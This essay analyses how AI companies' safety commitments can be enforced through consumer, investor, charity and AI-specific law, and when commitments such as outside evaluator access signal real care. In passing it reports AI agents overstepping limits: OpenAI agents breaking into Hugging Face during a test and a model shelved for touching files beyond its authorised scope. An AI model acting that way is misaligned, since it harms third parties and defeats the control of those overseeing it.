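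The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, since the FTC would need to compare the companies' statements to customers with their incident records. The agency could also argue that the companies' conduct was unfair, even if they had promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* noted that the FTC has already taken action against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

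When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body set up in October, so he may hear about incidents early. But a judge had found in August that the administration retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. An agency so close to the White House might interpret promises more strictly for companies the administration dislikes than for those it favors.

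### State consumer-protection suits

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be so agreeable that it reinforced delusions and sometimes encouraged self-harm, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

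OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Those measures may help its case on how it treats children now, but they don't settle whether its earlier statements were true.

These are the most direct attempts so far to enforce an AI company's safety claims. They concern a product's safety for its users, which is easier to litigate than a promise about biological weapons. A state can show a court what OpenAI told parents and what ChatGPT said to a particular child. In a case about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the state would have only the company's documents and expert opinion.

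The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI* reported that they also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. I doubt a court would order this because of misleading statements about a chatbot. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim about harm to residents' health that could succeed even if the company had promised nothing.

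### Investors

People who bought or sold a company's shares can sue if it misled them. In an ordinary federal fraud case, they must prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it. If they win, they receive damages, but the company doesn't normally have to make its models safer.

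Microsoft's shareholders would find it difficult to enforce a safety commitment. If Microsoft had told them that outside experts test its most capable models, and a leak showed that the company had skipped the tests on one, the share price might barely move. Without a fall in the price, shareholders would have little to claim.

Vague statements are harder still to challenge, as the case against SolarWinds shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company after hackers tampered with its product to reach its customers. In 2024 a judge let claims proceed over a detailed statement on the company's website about passwords and access controls. He dismissed claims based on more general assurances about security, which he considered too vague to mislead an investor. The commission dropped the remaining claims in 2025, so they never reached a verdict.

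Companies also have some protection for statements about the future that come with meaningful warnings, but not when they first sell shares to the public. Buyers can then sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, so a sentence about its safety reviews could soon carry much more legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post. If OpenAI describes its reviews in less detail to investors than on its website, the difference would be informative.

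No investor appears to have won damages over a frontier safety promise.

### Donors, and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave a few people another way to hold it to its mission. If donors give money for a specific charitable purpose, the law can treat the gift as a charitable trust. In California the attorney general can enforce the trust, and so can a trustee, a donor who set its terms or another person with a special interest in it. The general public can't, partly because courts want to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Someone therefore can't sue OpenAI for abandoning its charter just because they fear it has become reckless.

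Elon Musk had a better claim to be allowed to sue, since he co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. OpenAI argued that he had lost any right to sue by giving the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own donations and pass them on at the donor's suggestion. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument before the trial because she thought it would leave too many charitable gifts with nobody to enforce their terms.

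Musk still had to prove that his money came with the two conditions he alleged, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. Neither is a safety condition, although the founders had agreed that safety "should be a first-class requirement". A complete victory would have enforced only those two conditions, and making powerful models freely available might even have increased some dangers.

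He asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from their roles. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The damages were to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. To prove this, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and substantially helped, as one of the company's lawyers explained in Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). The most awkward evidence for Microsoft was a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Scott had heard of OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft's lawyers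 replied that nobody had told the company of any conditions on Musk's gifts, and that its own checks had found none. The email shows that Scott saw a conflict between the plans and what donors probably expected, but it is weaker evidence that he knew of a binding condition.

### Why the verdict left the substance undecided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

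Under the verdict form, jurors had to decide first whether a claim was late and, if it was, skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). They found the main claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The claim that Microsoft had assisted a breach also failed, because no breach had been established.

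OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said that the defences on timing and on the merits largely overlapped, because both relied on evidence that Musk had long known OpenAI needed a for-profit arm. The evidence did overlap, but the jurors could have reached the same verdict even if they thought OpenAI broke its word in 2019. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether Musk's accusation was true.

Under the time limits, the cut-off dates for Musk's claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk's public post in 2020 complaining that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" hurt his case, and Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing argument by telling the jury to remember it. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he couldn't have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023.

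Other safety promises could raise the same problem, because companies tend to weaken them in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step may have little evidence to show a court. If the donor waits until the pattern is obvious, the company can argue that the time to sue started with the first step and has run out.

Musk said he would appeal. He would normally have to wait until the other claims in the case were resolved, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. OpenAI opposed the request. When Mondaq reviewed the case some months later, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The appeal that International Business Times describes is in a different case, about trade secrets. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested Musk would have a hard time on appeal. She said in court that substantial evidence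 supported the jury's finding.

The remaining claims are mostly about competition, including whether Microsoft's exclusive licence and its role as OpenAI's exclusive computing supplier harmed rivals such as Musk's xAI. They also include false advertising, which a competitor can sue over if it loses business. The court appointed a mediator on 1 July, so the parties may settle without a ruling.

The pre-trial order also includes a California rule that treats a promise as a false statement if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. In November 2017 Brockman wrote privately that if OpenAI committed to being a nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read his notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. Few plaintiffs will find notes like these. A company that meant its promise and later changed its mind, as Anthropic appears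 to have done with its pledge to pause, hasn't committed this kind of fraud.

### The conditions set by Delaware and California

Attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, and two of them had power over OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and it operates in California. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection after more than a year of review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She worked closely with California's Rob Bonta. The main safety conditions were:

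- **Power to stop a release.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can oversee OpenAI's development of technology, require the company to reduce risks, and halt a release.
- **Priority for the mission.** When they make decisions about safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission. Shareholders' interests don't count.
- **Control of the board.** Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. Within a year, at least two members of the nonprofit's board had to be people who didn't also sit on the company's board.
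- **Access.** The nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research, intellectual property and staff resources.
- **Notice and meetings.** The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers over the company. Its directors meet their offices twice a year, and senior people from the company do so every quarter.

These conditions are far stronger than anything Microsoft and OpenAI have published about their agreement. They specify who can stop a release, and outsiders with legal powers receive regular reports. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, called the committee's power and the rule on directors "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

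Only the attorneys general can readily enforce the conditions. Their decision not to object depended on OpenAI meeting them, and both reserved the right to go to court. They would have to show that OpenAI had broken a condition, for instance by releasing a model after the committee had told it to wait. A judge could then order OpenAI to comply. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", in remarks quoted by Not for Private Gain. Neither attorney general appears to have sued over the conditions so far.

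The weak point is that the nonprofit may not use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. If the committee never objects to a release, the attorneys general would have no objection to enforce. OpenAI delayed a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026, but that doesn't show that the committee demanded the delay.

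The power to halt releases also covers only part of the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. The committee's power to oversee development might have applied if someone had told it about the test in time. The conditions bind OpenAI, so they give the committee no direct control over what Microsoft does with a model it already has.

### Laws that turn promises into duties

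California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making safety frameworks enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

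Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The state must prove a violation, such as that the developer failed to follow its framework or made a materially false statement about following it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. A company can revise its framework, but it has to publish important changes and its reasons within 30 days. The duties fall on whoever trains the model, so Microsoft doesn't take on OpenAI's duties when it resells OpenAI's models.

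The fine is small for companies of this size. Microsoft's recent revenue from OpenAI alone comes to about $1 million every 13 minutes. But a lawsuit would also give the state access to internal documents, and a company found to have ignored its own safety rules could lose customers. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All these enforcement routes depend on someone discovering the breach. Illinois has added safety audits, which could help. Without audits, a state may have to wait for a leak, an accident or a confession.

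The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Some have declined to sign it, but the Act's requirements still apply to them, so they have to show compliance in some other way.

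Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% of recent annual revenue would be roughly $11 billion. Members of the public can't bring a case, though companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules so far.

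### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If a court can punish only the breach of a precise promise, a company's lawyers have good reason to make its promises vague. For example, a developer's draft framework might say, "We will not release a model that raises a novice's success rate at this task by more than 20%." Releasing a model after a test showed a larger increase would be unlawful, so the lawyers might suggest, "We will consider appropriate mitigations where uplift is significant." The company could follow the same policy internally, but outsiders could no longer prove a breach.

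In an early dispute under SB 53, the campaign group The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that the company had left them out. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whichever side is right, OpenAI benefited from the ambiguity of a framework it had written itself.

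Vague commitments don't fully protect a company. The eight states' case rests partly on broad claims that ChatGPT is safe, and under consumer law, the impression a claim makes matters as well as its exact words. An empty framework can also put off business customers, who may want to know what they are buying.

The law can require precision. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, such as how the company sets its thresholds and uses outside assessors, but it lets each company choose the thresholds and how precisely to state them. A stricter law could require a framework to name the test, the result that triggers action, the official who must act and the deadline. It could also tell courts to interpret any ambiguity against the company that wrote the framework, so that companies would no longer benefit from vague drafting.

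Writing safety commitments into law works better for procedures than for numerical thresholds. Anthropic's large laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, so a legislature that set a threshold today could easily choose a bad one and then be slow to correct it. But lawmakers don't need to know how dangerous a model is to require an outside laboratory to test it, a named executive to sign the decision, and the company to publish the result within a month. I would start with those requirements and let regulators add thresholds as testing improves.

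### Which enforcers match which commitments

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | Likely remedy | Use so far on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract between companies | The other party, which can also waive the term | A binding term, a breach and usually its own loss | Damages; sometimes an order | No public case |
| Promise to a coalition | Fellow members, if their agreement gives them rights | Depends on the agreement | None published, beyond keeping a product off a list | No known expulsion |
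| Pledge to a government, such as the 2026 accord | Nobody directly; the FTC or states if a company misleads customers about it | A misleading claim that matters to customers | FTC order, with fines for breaking it; state penalties | FTC inquiry open; no announced case over the accord |
| Public claims that a product is safe | The FTC and state attorneys general | A misleading claim, or unfair harm | Orders, penalties and damages | Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI |
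| Safety framework | California's attorney general; New York's from January 2027; the European Commission where the framework is used to meet EU duties | Breach of the framework or of the law's own duties | Fines; in the EU, also restriction or withdrawal of a model | No known fine |
| Statements to investors | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A material false statement, usually with knowledge or recklessness | Damages or penalties | No known award over a frontier safety promise |
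| Terms of a charitable gift | The attorney general, trustees and some donors | A specific purpose and a breach of it, in time | Court orders; return of money to the charity | Musk's claims dismissed as late |
| OpenAI's restructuring conditions | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | That OpenAI broke a condition | A court order | No known case |

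## When does a safety commitment tell outsiders anything about a company?

A safety commitment tells outsiders something about a company if a careless company would lose more than it gained by making the same commitment. Most public pledges fail this test because companies lose almost nothing by signing them. Letting outside evaluators examine a company's systems and publish what they find comes closer to passing, and Anthropic started doing this in October 2026.

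Here, a careful company is one that would accept a large loss to prevent serious harm, and a careless company is one that wouldn't. Both will say they take safety seriously. Outsiders can't see which one would hold back a profitable model after a worrying test, so they have to judge by what each company does in public.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how such judgments can work. Employers can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive, and every applicant has a reason to claim that they will be. Spence showed that a degree can separate the two groups even if students learn nothing useful, as long as studying is easier for the productive ones. Suppose a degree takes an able applicant one year of hard work and a weaker applicant four. If employers pay graduates enough extra to justify one year of that work but not four,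 only the able applicants will study.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case, in which statements cost nothing. They found that this "cheap talk" can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things, but becomes vaguer and eventually useless as their interests diverge.

Suppose a company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of its oversight to match the risk, and the company wants it 10 points lower. The regulator can't trust an exact number, because the company would understate it, but it can trust a vaguer statement. If the company says "low risk" below 70 and "high risk" above, the regulator can set strictness to the average risk for each group, 35 or 85. At a risk of exactly 70, the company wants a strictness of 60, which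 is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which it says. Below 70 it prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie.

If the company wanted oversight 25 points lower, it would call every model low risk and the regulator would learn nothing. AI companies' general assurances to the public are probably closer to this case, because any company wants customers to think its models are safe.

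### When a pledge separates the careful from the careless

A commitment distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if it costs a careful company less than being believed is worth, and costs a careless company more. Suppose being believed is worth 100 and 30% of companies are careful.

If a pledge costs every company 1, all 100 sign. An outsider who picks a signer at random then has a 30% chance of finding a careful one, the same as before the pledge. The signature therefore convinces nobody, so the signers don't gain 100 either. They may sign anyway, because the pledge costs little and refusing might look bad.

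Now suppose a company can admit an auditor who is free to publish. This costs a careful company 20 in staff time and lost secrecy. A careless company has the same costs, but if the auditor is also likely to find and publish something that drives away its customers, its total expected cost might be 150. Only careful companies then admit the auditor, so outsiders can identify them.

| Commitment | Benefit of being believed | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who makes it |
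|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | 100 | 1 | 1 | Everyone |
| Admit an auditor who may publish | 100 | 20 | 150 | Careful companies |
| Admit an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish | 100 | 20 | 30 | Everyone |
| Admit an auditor who may publish, when more is at stake | 200 | 20 | 150 | Everyone |

The third row shows that an audit's terms matter as much as its existence, because a careless company can safely invite an auditor if it can suppress the report.

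The last row shows how a good signal can stop working when the stakes rise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in the context of how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country might behave well until it had the technology and then break its word, because the gains would far exceed any penalty. A company that expected to dominate the AGI market might reason the same way.

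Patell and Guest also point out that intentions and the people in charge change, so a signal that was accurate when it was sent can become outdated. This may have happened with Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University, and Toner was also a director of OpenAI at the time. They were writing for policymakers who have to assess the intentions of other countries and of companies. In CSET's summary, they divide costly signals into four types:

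- **Tying hands:** the sender pays only if it breaks its word. A company might publicly promise to test its models, and lose its reputation if it doesn't.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start and can't get the money back. Building a large testing facility is an example.
- **Installment costs:** the sender keeps paying in the future, for instance by submitting to continuing verification.
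- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but may recover the money later. A company might spend more to build a model whose reasoning people can follow, and then win customers who value this.

Some of these types separate careful companies from careless ones better than others. A rich but careless company can afford a testing facility as easily as a careful one, so the spending alone is little evidence of care. Tying hands works only if someone is likely to notice a broken promise. Continuing verification is the most promising of the four because it tends to be a greater burden for a company with something to hide.

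### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared actions by two AI companies. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for and reduced them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was well received by specialists but was less successful as a wider signal of the company's commitment to safety. The launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had made more of an impression. It alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster. OpenAI hadn't intended the launch to signal its attitude to risk, but people drew conclusions from it.

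*Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude more favourably. It classed the delay as an installment cost because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited, and said that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account on a podcast in 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said the company had feared starting an arms race, and that "probably the world gained a few months". He also said Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

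Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying Claude's release, but outsiders can verify only that Claude came out in March 2023, after ChatGPT. They mostly have to take Anthropic's word for how good the earlier version was and why it stayed private. A young company might also have lacked the computing power to serve millions of users, or wanted more time to improve the product. The delay is still better evidence of caution than a pledge, since a careless company with a finished chatbot would have had a strong reason to release it.

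### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Sam Altman objected when Toner, an OpenAI director, published a paper that criticized the company and praised its competitor. He reprimanded her in an email, saying that the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. Toner reportedly told the other directors that she wished she had phrased the passage better.

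Altman then spoke to directors one by one about replacing her. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the directors compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and saw the discussions as a normal boardroom debate.

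The pseudonymous writer Gwern suspected that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), he argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which Altman could have used to appoint sympathetic directors and control the board permanently. Gwern's theory fits the board's long failure to agree on new members, but it is an inference about Altman's motives. Altman's stated reason is also plausible, because a company under investigation would be unlikely to welcome such remarks from one of its directors.

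The paper was only part of the conflict between Altman and the directors. Criticism from a serving director deserves some extra weight because she risks her position by making it, and Toner did lose hers.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did, and OpenAI promised something similar.

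Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

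METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in a few narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained. Without that right, a company could describe an embarrassing finding as confidential and nobody would know.

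The laptops and desks cost Anthropic very little. The larger burden is the risk that METR will publish something damaging, which is an installment cost because it lasts as long as METR stays. A company that regularly ignored its own tests would be taking a much bigger risk than one that followed them, so this arrangement resembles the auditor in the second row of the table.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. NDTV reports that the company is developing three tiers of access:

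1. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. METR, in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

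The lowest tier is much weaker evidence that Anthropic is careful, because Anthropic could block the release of a bad report. The arrangement may still give Anthropic useful advice, and the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later. But an outsider who hears only that a company "works with independent evaluators" can't tell which arrangement it means. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this kind of problem among the basic ones for AI companies' signals, including how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it implies and how the signal's meaning shifts once companies have an incentive to imitate it. All six signers of the White House accord have promised an outside auditor or evaluator, so the phrase alone no longer distinguishes them.

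A month before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed such ties, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff.

METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, and Anthropic can remove METR, which a bank can't do to its regulator. Anthropic's comparison with inspectors placed inside banks is therefore too generous. But METR can provide useful evidence without a regulator's authority. If Anthropic revoked METR's access after a critical report, everyone would notice, and most people would think worse of the company. METR's lack of independence is a bigger problem, because it makes METR less likely to write a critical report. Anthropic's criteria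 say evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but they don't rule out friendships, and Anthropic chooses the evaluators.

The company had other reasons to invite outside evaluators. AI agents had attacked real companies during tests that summer, and developers were presenting outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. A company that wanted to avoid stricter regulation could have made the same offer. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

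According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, OpenAI's offer was still only a promise when Anthropic announced its terms. The promise constrains OpenAI somewhat, because Altman would look bad if he abandoned it. To learn more, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI's evaluators can publish without permission, what they can't see, and whether they can publicly object to redactions.

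### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model with this fault might change files it had no permission to touch while fixing an unrelated bug.

The delay probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. Developers recover much of what they spend on a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so they may never recover the revenue they lose to a delay. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the loss. It could still sell the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and its *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. If GPT-6.1 Terra met some of the same demand, the loss would be smaller.

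The main weakness of this signal is that outsiders can see only that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October. Only OpenAI and its testers know how bad the results were, or whether the company would have shelved a model that customers were less likely to complain about. A careless company in OpenAI's position might well have made the same decision, because an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was facing a federal inquiry and preparing to sell shares to the public.

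In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it was so good at hacking, according to *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing instead. Mythos worked well, so Anthropic was giving up sales of a product that people wanted. That makes the decision a somewhat better signal than OpenAI's, though calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. The TIME article described in CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) reports that leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models, so outsiders will learn less about a company from each new case.

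| Act | Type of signal | Cost | Who can verify it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits METR | Installment cost | Risk of damaging findings and leaks | METR; the public, once METR publishes | Heading off stricter regulation |
| OpenAI promises to admit evaluators | Tying hands | Embarrassment if it doesn't follow through | Anyone, once the terms are public | Keeping up with Anthropic |
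| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Mainly an installment cost | Lost sales for as long as it waits | Anyone can see the delay; only insiders know the reason | Avoiding a faulty product, lawsuits and trouble with regulators |

### Did a chemical industry pledge attract careful companies?

The best evidence on whether joining a voluntary safety scheme is a sign that a company is careful comes from the American chemical industry. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the industry's trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands.

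Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

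King and Lenox used pollution reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They compared companies as follows:

1. They took 246 toxic chemicals and gave more weight to the more dangerous ones, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
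2. They estimated how much pollution one would expect from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and measured how far each factory was above or below this.
3. They averaged the results for each company, then tested which companies joined and how quickly members and non-members improved.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, as were larger companies, those with well-known names and those in dirtier branches of the industry. Outsiders could therefore take membership as a sign that a company had a reputation to protect, but if anything it was also a sign that the company was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox thought dirty companies had more to gain from joining, because the scheme offered advice and a kind of insurance if something went wrong.

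Members didn't improve faster after joining either. From 1990, non-members reduced their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by less than two points. King and Lenox found that members also improved more slowly relative to their industry, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their pollution more accurately.

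Later research is more mixed. Economists who accounted for companies choosing whether to join estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic air pollution than comparable plants, but found that the programme had reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. It may have worked better against accidents because an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A former member of the association's public advisory panel, writing in *Environmental Ethics*, called self-regulation a partial success that still left room for abuse.

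The association later made compliance and auditing mandatory, according to Chemical Processing. There is some evidence that outside checks help. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that American factories certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard with outside audits, cut their pollution more than uncertified factories.

Wang and colleagues couldn't compare AI companies that had signed the White House commitments with those that hadn't, because all 16 companies they scored had signed. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report their pollution. Mandatory reports of AI incidents could eventually allow a similar study.

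### Does anyone reward AI companies for their pledges?

There doesn't appear to be a good study of how a company's share price, sales or job applications change after it signs an AI safety pledge, so the benefit of 100 in the example is an assumption. The true figure could be much smaller, and it probably differs between customers, investors and recruits.

The evidence on how outsiders respond to safety commitments is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, they said they would put safety first, and people worried about AI responded by investing in the company and encouraging engineers to work there. But if Amodei is right about the consumer market, the public rewarded OpenAI for releasing a chatbot first. The Department of War punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions, while some employees of Anthropic's competitors supported the company in court.

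If careful companies gain little from being believed, few of them will pay for expensive signals. In the worked example, admitting the auditor costs a careful company 20, so it would refuse if being believed were worth only 10.

### How a partner's reputation transfers

Microsoft's reputation for safety depends partly on OpenAI's, because its customers use OpenAI's models and may not know which company is responsible for what. The chemical industry had a similar problem after Bhopal. According to King and Lenox, industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry as a whole, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

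Microsoft benefits when customers trust OpenAI's safety tests, because those customers have more reason to buy OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI benefits too, since a hospital or a bank might assume that Microsoft's lawyers and engineers looked closely at OpenAI before putting its models into Microsoft's products.

Microsoft's continued partnership with OpenAI is weak evidence that OpenAI is careful. Microsoft sees things that the public can't, but it also earns a lot of revenue from OpenAI, which gives it a reason to stay even if OpenAI is careless. Outsiders would learn a lot more if Microsoft gave up that revenue over a safety dispute.

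Either company in a partnership can be blamed for what the other does. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint review, yet that decision came up in a trial about OpenAI's conduct and in articles about OpenAI's safety record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft was involved, but a customer using OpenAI's agents through Azure would have had good reason to ask Microsoft whether it could happen again.

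Microsoft has some protection from AI scandals because it sells many other products. King and Lenox noted that General Electric had a large chemical business but that people didn't generally think of it as a chemical company. They also found that companies focused on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care. By the same logic, a scandal at OpenAI would do far more damage to OpenAI than to Microsoft. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic and its own models also make it easier for Microsoft to distance itself from OpenAI. No published study appears to have measured any of these effects.

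### A defence of cheap pledges

A pledge that reveals nothing when a company signs it can become informative later, because it gives outsiders a standard to judge the company by. Wang and colleagues could score companies in 2025 only because those companies had said in 2023 what they would do. Without the commitments, a company that published no safety evaluations could have replied that it had never promised any.

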